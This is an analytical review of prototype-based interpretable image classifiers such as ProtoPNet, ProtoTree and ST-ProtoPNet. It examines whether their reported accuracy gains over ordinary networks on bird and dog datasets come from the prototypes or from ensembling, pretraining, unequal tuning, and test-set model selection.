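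The main comparisons for ProtoTree, Deformable ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet all leave out an ensemble of ordinary networks. The closest thing to one is TranSlider, a rival model in the ProtoTree comparison, which its paper's title describes as "transfer ensemble learning". It scored 85.8% on birds, below an ensemble of three ProtoTrees. But even if TranSlider combines several networks, it isn't an ensemble of ordinary ResNet-50s, which would isolate the effect of ProtoTree's prototypes.

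Ordinary networks should gain from ensembling too, since averaging out errors doesn't depend on prototypes. None of these papers measures that gain, but their baselines show how large it would have to be to match the prototype ensembles. For each of the five prototype ensembles whose backbones are known, the table below lists the best ordinary network among the same three backbones and the number of points an ordinary ensemble would need to gain over it.

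| Prototype ensemble | Images | Ensemble (%) | Best ordinary member (%) | Gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Cropped birds | 84.8 | ResNet-34, 82.3 | 2.5 |
| ProtoPNet | Full birds | 80.8 | DenseNet-161, 80.0 | 0.8 |
| ProtoPNet | Cars | 91.4 | ResNet-34, 92.6 | None |
| TesNet | Cropped cars | 93.1 | ResNet-34, 92.6 | 0.5 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | Cropped cars | 93.8 | ResNet-34, 92.6 | 1.2 |

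The ordinary networks' scores on full bird images come from Donnelly and colleagues, and those on cars from Wang and colleagues, so most rows compare networks that different groups trained. This probably matters little for full bird images, because Donnelly and colleagues also retrained ProtoPNet on them, and their scores were within 0.4 points of the 2019 ones for all three backbones.

The row for ProtoPNet on cars is less certain because the published baselines differ. The 3-point limit that Chen and colleagues report puts their ordinary ResNet-34 at 89.1% or lower, but the one that Wang and colleagues list scored 92.6%. An ensemble of three ProtoPNets looks clearly better than the 2019 baseline but worse than the later one.

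We can also estimate how ensembles of ordinary networks would score by assuming that they gain as much from ensembling as ProtoPNets did. On cropped birds, the ProtoPNet ensemble was 5.7 points above the average of its members and 4.6 above the best one. Adding these gains to the ordinary networks' scores puts their ensemble at 85.0% or 86.9%, 0.2 to 2.1 points above the ProtoPNet ensemble. On full images, the same calculation gives 83.0% or 85.1%, a lead of 2.2 to 4.3 points. These estimates are rough, because ordinary networks may gain less from ensembling if their mistakes are more alike than those of ProtoPNets. But they suggest that an ensemble of ProtoPNets can match a single ordinary network while still trailing an ensemble of ordinary networks by much of the original gap.

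An ordinary ensemble would have a harder time matching ST-ProtoPNet's result on cropped birds. The best ordinary network that Wang and colleagues list for cropped birds scored 82.2%, so an ensemble would need to gain 5.7 points to reach the 87.9% of three ST-ProtoPNets. No ensemble tested on birds in these papers gained that much over its best member. ST-ProtoPNet also leads without ensembling, since a single network scored 86.1%. Adding more networks can't show whether this lead comes from prototypes being better than an ordinary layer or from a weak baseline.

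Nauta and colleagues conclude that their results call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability into question. Their ensemble shows that a readable model can be as accurate as a good single black box. It doesn't rule out a trade-off, because an ensemble of the same number of ordinary networks might be more accurate still.

### How much longer the explanation becomes

Each added network has its own prototypes, so three ProtoPNets have up to 6,000 for the bird species instead of 2,000. The ProtoTree counts below come from Nauta and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the number of prototypes per class. The counts for ST-ProtoPNet on full images are based on the assumption that each ensemble member has 40 prototypes per class, like the best single network.

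| Model on birds | One network | Three networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 6,000 | – |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 605 | 1,008 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2,000 | – | 10,000 |
| ST-ProtoPNet, cropped | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| ST-ProtoPNet, full | 8,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 |

Each prototype in the Deformable ProtoPNet ensemble also has four parts, which makes 40,000 parts in all.

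A person doesn't have to look at all of these prototypes to understand one prediction. In ProtoPNet, the prototypes that matter most for a species are its own, because the weights linking it to other species' prototypes end up near zero. To check why an ensemble classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow rather than a Brewer's sparrow, a person would compare 30 prototypes for each species instead of 10, or 60 image patches instead of 20. Nauta and colleagues, however, argue that a user must analyse all 2,000 prototypes to understand a single ProtoPNet prediction, because every one contributes to the scores.

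ProtoTree gives a person far fewer prototypes to read. At test time, it can classify a photograph using a single path through the tree, which passes at most nine prototypes and about eight on average. With five trees, a person would read at most 45, compared with 2,000. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble's extra accuracy comes "at the cost of explanation size".

The full ensemble's 87.2% accuracy may not carry over exactly to the version with 45 prototypes, because the published tests of single-path prediction are on individual trees. A tree normally sends each photograph down both sides of every branch with different weights, and its prediction blends all the leaves. For a single tree, using only the most likely path gives the same answer on 99.9% of the test photographs. But most leaves hold almost all their probability on one class, so five trees that each follow one path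 come close to casting five equal votes. The ensemble would then lose the information about each tree's confidence, which is part of what makes averaging work.

Wang and colleagues compared ProtoPNets with 10 and 40 prototypes per class on full bird images. The larger number raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the backbone. With DenseNet-161, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.5%. The 2019 ensemble reached 80.8% with only 30 prototypes per class across three networks. Most of an ensemble's gain therefore seems to come from combining different networks rather than from having more prototypes.

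### Is a sum of scoring sheets still a scoring sheet?

Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that an ensemble is harder to interpret. They compared a ProtoPNet to a scoring sheet, on which each prototype earns a species some points and the species with the most points wins. Adding the totals of three sheets gives the same result as writing all the rows on one sheet and adding them up. The combined model therefore has the same form as a single ProtoPNet, with more prototypes per class.

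Each class score is a weighted sum of similarities, so adding the scores from several networks gives another weighted sum. The combined score sheet therefore shows the ensemble's whole decision, which is an advantage over an ordinary ensemble. ProtoTree's averaging is almost as easy to follow, since a person can read the probabilities from each tree and average them.

But the rows of the combined sheet are harder to compare than the rows of a single network's sheet. Each network has its own features, so a similarity of 3 doesn't mean the same degree of resemblance in a VGG-19 as in a DenseNet-121. The vectors can even differ in length, because Chen and colleagues chose it from 128, 256 and 512 by cross-validation. If a patch differs from a prototype by 0.02 in every number, then with 128 numbers the squared distance is 0.051 and the similarity is 3.0. With 512, the squared distance is 0.205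 and the similarity drops to 1.8, although each number matches equally well. Training adapts each network's features and weights to its own scale, so the predictions needn't suffer, but a person reading the sheet has no such adjustment.

The combined sheet can also contain contradictions. One network may match the bird's head to a clay-coloured sparrow while another matches it to a Brewer's sparrow. The sheet shows the points for each species but not why the networks disagree, and the ensemble gains its accuracy in exactly these cases. In the example with invented scores, a person would see that the ResNet-34 outweighed two other networks, but not whether it should have.

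For these reasons, Chen and colleagues answer the charge that an ensemble of ProtoPNets is a black box, but they don't show that it is as easy to check as one ProtoPNet. Wang and colleagues go further and claim that combining the two branches of ST-ProtoPNet involves no loss of interpretability. That is more plausible for their cropped-bird model, which splits the usual ten prototypes per class into five of each type, so its explanations are no longer than ProtoPNet's. Three of these networks together have 30 prototypes per class, the same as the 2019 ensemble, and are 1.8 points more accurate than the best single one.

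## How pretraining and the choice of baseline change the gap on birds

The best single ST-ProtoPNet on full bird photographs uses a ResNet-50 backbone and scores 88.0%. Wang and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 at 78.7%. The gap is 9.3 points, or about 539 of the 5,794 CUB test photographs, but most of it probably comes from the images used to pretrain the backbone rather than from the prototypes.

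### The ResNet-50 scores and their weights

Prototype papers usually start from ImageNet weights, but several make an exception for ResNet-50 on birds. They start it from weights trained on iNaturalist, the large collection of wildlife photographs. These are the published scores on full CUB images:

| Model with a ResNet-50 backbone | Prototypes per class | Accuracy (%) | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
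| Ordinary network | None | 78.7 | Not stated |
| ProtoPNet | 10 | 81.1 | iNaturalist |
| ProtoTree | About 1 (202 in all) | 82.2 | Not stated beside the score |
| ProtoPNet | 40 | 84.8 | iNaturalist |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 10, with four parts each | 86.4 | iNaturalist |
| TesNet | 40 | 87.3 | iNaturalist |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 40 | 88.0 | iNaturalist |

Donnelly and colleagues started their ResNet-50 from iNaturalist weights and every other backbone from ImageNet weights. They presumably did the same for the ProtoPNets they retrained for comparison, including the one that scored 81.1%. Wang and colleagues did the same for full bird images but kept ImageNet weights for dogs. In their comparison, TesNet scored 87.3%, and 86.5% with only 10 prototypes per class. The pretraining behind ProtoTree's 82.2% is uncertain, because Donnelly and colleagues quote the score without naming the weights.

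ProtoPNet's two scores are consistent because the higher one comes from a model with four times as many prototypes. But they are easy to misread because Donnelly and colleagues also report 84.8% on cropped images and 81.1% on full images for the three-network ProtoPNet ensembles.

### Why wildlife photographs help

A pretrained network has already learned features for the distinctions its first dataset required. ImageNet has a few dozen kinds of bird among its 1,000 classes, and distinguishing classes such as trucks and teapots requires little fine detail. Many iNaturalist labels are species, so a network trained on them has to separate birds that differ only in a wing bar or the streaks on the breast. CUB requires similar distinctions, and its training set is too small for a network to learn many such features from scratch.

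iNaturalist's photographs also resemble CUB's uncropped ones, since both often show animals outdoors that are small in the frame or half hidden by leaves. Some of CUB's 200 species probably appear among iNaturalist's labels too. If so, pretraining on iNaturalist works partly like adding training photographs of the test classes.

None of these advantages depends on prototypes. An ordinary classification layer on the same backbone would receive the same features.

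Donnelly and colleagues' results show how much of the accuracy comes from the features before any refinement of the prototypes. Their smallest model had one prototype per species, made of nine movable parts, and scored 81.5%, already 2.8 points above the ordinary network. They also trained versions with and without movable parts, the angular margin (a training penalty that pushes classes further apart) and the loss that keeps prototype parts different from one another, and every version scored between 85.2% and 86.4%. Wang and colleagues' new loss terms, the main idea of their paper, raised accuracy from 86.5% to 88.0%. These design choices changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, in models that scored 7 to 9 points above the baseline.

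### Which weights did the baseline use?

Donnelly and colleagues don't state which weights their ordinary ResNet-50 started from. Wang and colleagues give learning rates and schedules for their own model but no training details for the baseline. They almost certainly reprinted the full-image baseline scores from Donnelly and colleagues, because the two sets match to the decimal on all seven backbones.

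ProtoPNet's scores on three sizes of ResNet strongly suggest that its ResNet-50 version started from better pretrained weights than its ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 versions, which both started from ImageNet. With 10 prototypes per class, ProtoPNet scores 72.4% on ResNet-34, 81.1% on ResNet-50 and 74.3% on ResNet-152. Without better starting weights, it is hard to explain why ResNet-50 would beat a network three times as deep by 6.8 points. The ordinary networks score 76.0%, 78.7% and 79.2% in the same order, a smooth rise that gives no sign of special weights for ResNet-50.

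All the prototype models show this jump. The table gives the accuracy gap in points, with negative values where the prototype model was more accurate.

| Prototype model | ResNet-34 gap | ResNet-50 gap | ResNet-152 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, 10 per class | 3.6 | −2.4 | 4.9 |
| ProtoPNet, 40 per class | 1.9 | −6.1 | 3.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | −0.8 | −7.7 | −0.4 |
| TesNet, 40 per class | −0.5 | −8.6 | −0.9 |
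| ST-ProtoPNet, 40 per class | −2.2 | −9.3 | −2.0 |

ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary network on ResNet-50 but less accurate on both neighbouring backbones. Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet roughly tie with their baselines except on ResNet-50, where they lead by about 8 points. ST-ProtoPNet does lead on the neighbouring backbones, but only by about 2 points.

ST-ProtoPNet's larger lead with ResNet-50 on birds comes from the pretrained weights, not the architecture. On Stanford Dogs, where Wang and colleagues started ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights like the other networks, its lead over the ordinary networks is similar across architectures, at 2.3 points with ResNet-34, 2.6 with ResNet-50 and 2.0 with ResNet-152.

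The comparison on birds seems to be between an ordinary network with ImageNet weights and a prototype model with iNaturalist weights, so the two differ in pretraining as well as in the prototype layer. A fair test also needs an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Neither Donnelly and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report one with stated iNaturalist weights, and neither do the later papers that reuse the scores.

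The table allows a rough estimate of how an ordinary ResNet-50 would score with the wildlife weights. For each prototype model, the gain from the weights can be estimated as the difference between its ResNet-50 gap and the average of its two neighbouring gaps. For Deformable ProtoPNet, the neighbouring gaps average −0.6, so the weights account for about 7.1 points of its 7.7-point lead. Across the five rows, the gain ranges from 6.7 to 8.7 points. If the ordinary ResNet-50 gained as much, it would score between 85% and 87%. ST-ProtoPNet would still lead by roughly 1 to 3 points, but the ProtoPNet with 10 prototypes per class would be 4 to 6 points behind instead of 2.4 ahead.

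This estimate could be wrong in either direction. An ordinary network averages over the whole image, so a sharp detector for a wing bar might help it less than it helps a prototype model, and part of the 9.3 points would then come from prototypes. Alternatively, the baseline may have started from iNaturalist and lost the advantage through poor training. The 78.7% would then reflect bad tuning, and beating it would be little evidence that prototypes help. Training one more ordinary network would settle this and take less compute than training any of the prototype models.

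### The 78.7% baseline in later work

The figure still appears in later work. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) presents a model that keeps a trained network's weights fixed and replaces only its final layers with an interpretable version. Its baselines on full bird images are 76.0% for ResNet-34, 78.7% for ResNet-50 and 78.2% for DenseNet-121. These are the same as the baselines in Donnelly and colleagues' paper, so they were probably taken from it.

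Here the pretraining mismatch puts a prototype model, InfoDisent, at a disadvantage. With ResNet-34, InfoDisent scores 78.3% and ST-ProtoPNet 78.2%. With ResNet-50, InfoDisent gains only 1.2 points, to 79.5%, while ST-ProtoPNet gains 9.8, to 88.0%. InfoDisent's ResNet-50 was very likely pretrained on ImageNet, which would make it the only prototype model in the ResNet-50 column that is comparable with the 78.7% baseline. Its 0.8-point lead over that baseline amounts to 46 photographs, which is near the limit of what chance in the choice of test images could produce.

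Scores with iNaturalist weights are still useful for ranking prototype models against each other, as long as the models all started from the same weights. The rise from ProtoPNet's 84.8% to ST-ProtoPNet's 88.0%, at 40 prototypes per class, is a fair measure of progress among prototype models.

### Published baselines disagree

An ordinary network's score depends on who trained it, and pretraining is only one reason. Struski and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on birds cropped to the bounding box, and their ResNet-50 reached 83.2%. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and Carretero and colleagues measured 72.6% for theirs. These published accuracies on the same dataset differ by up to 11.9 points, more than three times the largest loss that Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet in 2019.

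Struski and colleagues report 83.8% accuracy for ConvNeXt-Tiny, Carretero and colleagues report 84.2%, and Janusz and colleagues report 88.4%. Its advantage over ResNet-50 also varies, from 0.6 points in the first study to 11.6 in the second and 3.9 in the third.

Cropping explains some of this. The ResNet-50 of Struski and colleagues scores 4.5 points higher on cropped birds than the full-image result in their paper, and the 2019 ProtoPNets showed a similar difference of 4.4 to 5.8 points. But if the full-image result was copied from another paper, two different groups trained the networks, and the 4.5 points include the effect of anything else they did differently.

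Struski and colleagues got the lower ConvNeXt-Tiny score even though they used cropped images, which are easier, so cropping can't explain the difference. Janusz and colleagues describe "random resized cropping", which cuts a different random region out of each training photograph without using the annotated box around the bird. This suggests that they tested on whole photographs. If so, the true difference between the two recipes is larger than 4.6 points.

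The recipe is the likeliest cause. Janusz and colleagues trained with a modern set of augmentations, which alter the training images so that the network can't memorise them:

- TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen distortion, such as a rotation or a colour change, at a random strength.
- MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, so the network might see an image that is 70% sparrow and 30% wren.
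- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label in proportion to the area.

They also softened the labels slightly, which discourages overconfidence, and used a search to choose the learning rate and weight decay. All of these changes should help most on a dataset with 30 photographs per class. They don't report how much each change contributed to the baselines, so we can't divide the 4.6 points among the changes.

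Janusz and colleagues kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy, but CUB has no official validation set. If they used the test images instead, their scores are too high, perhaps by the 0.2 to 2.1 points that choosing versions by test accuracy added in *This Looks Better than That*.

Even two groups that both start from a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights can begin several points apart in ImageNet accuracy. The weights that Janusz and colleagues used score 80.85%, while those that most researchers used in 2019 score about 76%.

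Papers sometimes report similar baselines. For an ordinary ResNet-34 on cropped birds, Chen and colleagues reported 82.3% in 2019, Wang and colleagues 82.2%, and Struski and colleagues 82.4%. The large differences appear when a group changes the training recipe, the pretrained weights or the cropping, and tables that collect scores from several papers rarely record all three.

### One score as a win and a loss

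InfoDisent with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone scored 84.1% on birds. Struski and colleagues compare it with their own ordinary network, which scored 83.8%, so InfoDisent is 0.3 points (17 photographs) ahead and makes 2% fewer mistakes. Janusz and colleagues list the same 84.1% alongside their baseline of 88.4%, so InfoDisent is 4.3 points (249 photographs) behind and makes 37% more mistakes.

The same thing happens to PIP-Net, which scored 84.3%, and the reverse happens to ProtoQuant. The table shows each model's accuracy gap against the three published ConvNeXt-Tiny baselines.

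| Prototype model | Accuracy (%) | Gap from 83.8% | Gap from 84.2% | Gap from 88.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoDisent | 84.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| ProtoQuant | 87.6 | −3.8 | −3.4 | 0.8 |

For InfoDisent, the comparison with 83.8% better shows how much the interpretable layers reduce accuracy, because InfoDisent keeps the backbone's weights fixed and Struski and colleagues trained both models on the same cropped images. The 4.3-point gap also includes the difference between two groups' ways of training a ConvNeXt-Tiny. For the same reason, the fairer comparison for ProtoQuant is with the network that Janusz and colleagues trained themselves, which is 0.8 points more accurate.

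The ranking of the two prototype models depends on whether they are compared on raw accuracy or against their own baselines. ProtoQuant is 3.5 points more accurate than InfoDisent, but its baseline is 4.6 points more accurate than InfoDisent's, so InfoDisent does 1.1 points better relative to its baseline. However, InfoDisent's 0.3-point lead over its baseline is well within chance, and a weaker network probably leaves an added layer more room to improve on it.

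The problem also appears on dogs, with a backbone whose pretraining isn't in dispute. ST-ProtoPNet with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 85.7%. That is 2.6 points above the ordinary ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues list (83.1%), but 1.7 below the one in the InfoDisent study (87.4%) and 3.3 below the one in the ProtoQuant study (89.0%). With 8,580 test photographs, all three gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images.

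## ProtoPNeXt: how much progress came from tuning

By 2023, papers on prototype networks were reporting accuracies on bird classification several points above the original ProtoPNet's. Each paper credited a new component, such as movable parts or a second set of prototypes, but each research group had also chosen its own learning rates, loss weights and training length. In *This Looks Better than That*, Frank Willard, Luke Moffett and colleagues at Duke University tested whether the gains came from the new components or from better settings. They conclude that the original ProtoPNet matches its successors with one small change, cosine similarity, and a systematic search for good settings. Their results support most of this, though the newer models still lead on several backbones.

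### One framework and a fixed budget

Because ProtoPNeXt builds every model from interchangeable pieces, Willard and colleagues could change one piece and leave the rest alone. They compared three versions:

- The original ProtoPNet, which measures similarity by Euclidean distance.
- The same network with cosine similarity.
- A network with cosine similarity and deformable (movable-part) prototypes.

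The ProtoPNeXt study trained each version on full bird photographs with six backbones. Five started from ImageNet weights. The ResNet-50 started from the iNaturalist weights of the ProtoTree study, so its scores are best compared with those of other models pretrained on wildlife photographs. The study chose the settings by accuracy on a held-out 10% of the training photographs, about 600 in total, or three per species.

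The search covered nine settings, including the number of prototypes per class (1 to 16), the learning rate, the weights of the extra loss terms and the length of training before the first projection. Deformable prototypes added four more. Trying every combination would take far too long, so Willard and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a fast-to-compute statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the accuracy of untried settings. It then trains a network with settings that look promising or whose predicted accuracy is very uncertain.

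Each search ran for three days on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-days. The searches across three versions and six backbones used up to 216 GPU-days in total. Giving each search a fixed amount of computation is fairer than giving it a fixed number of runs, because the extra computation a slow or complicated model needs counts against its limit. The two cosine versions took 1,713 runs in total, or about 140 per search.

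### Distance and direction

Where ProtoPNet uses the squared distance between a patch z and a prototype p, cosine similarity uses the angle between the two vectors:

cos(z, p) = (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

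Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can rank patches differently. For the prototype (3, 4), the patch (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so its squared distance is 25 and its cosine is 1. The patch (4, 3) points in a slightly different direction, with a squared distance of 2 and a cosine of 0.96. The better match is therefore (4, 3) by Euclidean distance and (6, 8) by cosine similarity.

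The length of a feature vector often reflects how strongly the backbone responds to a pattern, so the same sparrow's head might give a long vector in good light and a short one in shadow. Carmichael and colleagues noticed that length dominated the similarities under Euclidean distance and used cosine distance in their model.

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(z, p), so the two measures rank all patches identically. The remaining difference is the formula that turns a distance into a similarity. ProtoPNet's logarithm is steep near zero and almost flat further out. A small change in squared distance affects the similarity about a thousand times as much at 0.1 as at 10, so a prototype that starts far from every useful patch gets a very weak signal during training. The cosine doesn't have this problem because it falls linearly with the squared distance between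 unit vectors. This might explain why cosine models are easier to train, but Willard and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

On all six backbones, the cosine models were much more accurate than the Euclidean ones, both in general and when comparing the best of each. The first cosine settings tried beat the best Euclidean model from the 12-day search on every backbone. The cosine models stopped improving within 50 of the 288 available GPU-hours on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, and within 100 on the others.

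Tuning alone did not bring the original ProtoPNet up to the accuracy of newer models. Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, a much smaller change of method than the newer papers advertise. TesNet already used cosine similarity in 2021, and Donnelly and colleagues built Deformable ProtoPNet partly on TesNet, so both models' gains over ProtoPNet include its effect. We can't say exactly how many points of accuracy it adds, because Willard and colleagues show the Euclidean results only in charts.

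Not everyone has adopted the change. When Schlinge and colleagues compared prototype models in 2025, their ProtoPNet still used the original squared Euclidean distance.

### Results by backbone

The main results table in *This Looks Better than That* appears to have its DenseNet and VGG headings swapped. The ordinary-network scores under DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 match those Donnelly and colleagues give for VGG-16 and VGG-19, and vice versa. The tuned models' scores also match a second table in the paper only when the headings are swapped. The table below uses the corrected headings. Its first three columns of scores come from Donnelly and colleagues, and the last two give the scores of the tuned cosine models with the best validation accuracy.

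| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | ProtoPNet, 2021 re-run (%) | Deformable ProtoPNet (%) | Tuned, rigid prototypes (%) | Tuned, deformable prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |
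| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 85.5 |

With cosine similarity and a hyperparameter search, the rigid ProtoPNet gained 1.5 to 5.3 accuracy points over the 2021 re-run. It matched Deformable ProtoPNet on ResNet-50 and came within half a point on DenseNet-161. On the other four backbones it was 1.5 to 3.5 points behind.

Willard and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy on two of the six backbones, ResNet-50 (87.0%) and DenseNet-161 (80.9%). Both scores come from the models that did best on the test photographs. The DenseNet-161 model beats the Deformable ProtoPNet with fixed parts (80.8%) but not the version with moving parts (81.2%). On ResNet-50, ST-ProtoPNet had already reached 88.0% in 2023, with 40 prototypes per class.

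The tuned models had two disadvantages. They learned from 90% of the training photographs, while the released code of the older models has no validation set and so presumably trains on all of them. When Chong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the car photographs, ProtoPNet lost 1.8 points of accuracy. Willard and colleagues also kept a 7 by 7 feature grid, while Donnelly and colleagues describe a 14 by 14 grid for Deformable ProtoPNet, which gives a small bird four times as many cells. Either difference could account for much of the remaining gap, so this experiment doesn't show that the other parts of Deformable ProtoPNet are needed.

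Letting the parts of a prototype move added almost nothing to accuracy in the tuned models, where rigid prototypes scored between 0.2 points lower and 1.6 points higher than deformable ones. Only the 1.6-point difference, on DenseNet-161, is too large to be explained by the choice of test photographs. Willard and colleagues suggest that the four extra settings made the deformable model harder to optimise, and it took longer to reach its best accuracy. Their version of the deformable model also differs slightly from the original in how it computes features between grid cells.

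Donnelly and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. With four-part prototypes, letting the parts move changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.4 points on seven backbones. Movement helped a lot only for nine-part prototypes on the two VGG networks, where it added 5.9 and 4.3 points.

### The ordinary networks had no search

In the same table, the 2021 ProtoPNet trails its ordinary-network baselines by an average of 2.3 points in accuracy, while the tuned rigid model leads them by 0.5. These averages exclude ResNet-50. The tuned model is ahead on both VGG networks and DenseNet-161 and behind on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

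The baselines in ProtoPNeXt are the 2021 scores, unchanged. The prototype models got a 12 GPU-day search for good settings on each backbone, and the ordinary networks got none. This doesn't affect the question Willard and colleagues asked, which was how prototype models compare with one another. But it matters a lot for estimating how much accuracy prototypes lose, because a search that added one point to the ordinary networks would put them ahead again. That is a modest gain on this dataset. Published scores for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny differ by up to 4.6 points, and the training recipe alone probably explains most of that gap.

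A fair test would give the ordinary network the same 90% of the photographs and the same 12 GPU-days. It would probably need less GPU time, since it has no number of prototypes, projection schedule or extra loss weights to tune.

Willard and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stanford Dogs with three backbones, using only cosine similarity and half the computation. With rigid prototypes, the tuned model scored 85.4% on DenseNet-161, against 84.1% for the ordinary network and 77.3% for an earlier ProtoPNet. On VGG-19 the three scores were 78.8%, 77.3% and 73.6%. The leads of 1.3 and 1.5 points over the ordinary networks are slightly larger than the chance variation expected with 8,580 test photographs, but these baselines, too, were copied from earlier work. Deformable prototypes scored 3.6 and 4.5 points lower than rigid ones on these two backbones.

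The ResNet-50 reached only 66.8% accuracy on Stanford Dogs. It probably kept its weights from pretraining on wildlife photographs, which would be a disadvantage because the Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet.

### Choosing the winner on the test photographs

Carmichael and colleagues read the released code for ProtoPNet and found no validation set. After every pass through the training data, the program measures accuracy on the test photographs and, if it exceeds 70%, saves the network with that accuracy in the file name. They also report that the code lets test accuracy influence when training stops.

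Later projects reused this code and picked up the same habit. In Carmichael and colleagues' comparison, all nine prototype models with public code, including TesNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet, lack a validation set. They found no code to check for ST-ProtoPNet. The code shows what a researcher could see, but not how each group picked the model it published.

For each search, Willard and colleagues report two winners, one picked on validation accuracy and one on test accuracy. Comparing them gives an estimate of how much this choice matters. The table shows the test-picked winner and its lead in test accuracy over the validation-picked one.

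| Backbone | Rigid, picked on test (%) | Increase (points) | Deformable, picked on test (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.7 | 0.5 | 75.1 | 0.7 |
| VGG-19 | 74.9 | 0.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 75.3 | 0.9 | 75.1 | 1.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.6 | 2.1 | 77.0 | 1.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.9 | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 0.6 | 86.8 | 1.3 |

The increase averaged about 0.9 points for rigid prototypes and 1.3 for deformable ones. On dogs it was smaller, between 0 and 0.7 points.

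Luck alone could produce increases of this size. Suppose a search trains 140 equally good networks, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 10% of the test photographs. Their scores would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points, and the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations, or roughly 0.8 points, above the average.

The increases in the table are probably somewhat larger than the inflation due to chance alone, because 600 validation photographs are too few to identify the best network reliably. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 600 photographs is 1.6 points. The network with the top validation score may therefore be slightly worse than the best one in the search, and the network picked on test photographs may actually be more accurate.

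If both sides of a comparison picked their networks on the test photographs, some of the inflation would cancel. How much would cancel depends on how many networks each side trained. Under the same assumptions, luck adds 0.3 points to the best of five networks and 0.8 to the best of 140, so a researcher who tried 140 prototype models and five ordinary ones would give the prototype models a half-point advantage. That is small beside the gaps of 3 points or more in the 2019 results, but about as large as some of the improvements from one prototype model to the next, including the 0.6 points by which the test-picked ResNet-50 beats Deformable ProtoPNet.

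Willard and colleagues also found that deformable models lost less accuracy between the validation and test photographs, 0.9 points on average against 1.3 for rigid ones. They report a p-value of less than 0.001 for this difference over the 1,713 runs, but their test treats the runs as independent. Runs within each search share the same photographs and backbone, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

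### Searching for accuracy and better prototypes together

A model could buy accuracy with prototypes that nobody can interpret. Willard and colleagues therefore ran a second set of searches, again with 12 GPU-days each, that rewarded the product of accuracy and a prototype score. The score is the average of three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Consistency is higher when a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird, such as the head, across photographs.
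- Stability is higher when adding random noise to a photograph doesn't change what a prototype matches.
- Sparsity is higher when the model has fewer prototypes. For prototypes with a single part, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes, so one prototype per species scores 1 and ten per species score 0.1.

They ran this search on three backbones and compared its most accurate model with the most accurate one from the first search, choosing both by validation accuracy. The prototype score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points. Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +1.3 points. It fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all three backbones with rigid prototypes and rose on two of the three with deformable ones. None of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce.

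Such an improvement is possible because many networks have almost the same accuracy but very different prototypes, and a search that rewards only accuracy doesn't favor networks with readable ones. One of Willard and colleagues' models scores 86.2% on birds with 253 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, and a person could look through all 253 in a few minutes.

The ProtoPNeXt paper concludes that better prototypes do not have to reduce accuracy. But in its appendix, the models chosen by the product of accuracy and prototype score have better prototype scores and lower accuracy. The table shows the rigid prototypes, with accuracy first and prototype score second.

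| Backbone | Accuracy search, picked on accuracy | Joint search, picked on accuracy | Joint search, picked on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.1 / 50.6 | 73.5 / 63.6 | 69.8 / 87.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.7 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 73.6 | 77.9 / 85.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4 / 67.6 | 86.2 / 81.4 | 83.8 / 85.9 |

From the first column of results to the second, the prototype score rises by about 13 points while accuracy falls by less than one point on average. From the first column to the last, accuracy falls by 2.6 to 4.3 points, which is too much to be chance. The later improvements in prototype quality therefore reduced accuracy more than the first ones did. The ResNet-50, for example, lost 2.4 points of accuracy while gaining its last 4.5 points of prototype score. More computation might find models that do better on both measures, but with the computation used here there was a trade-off.

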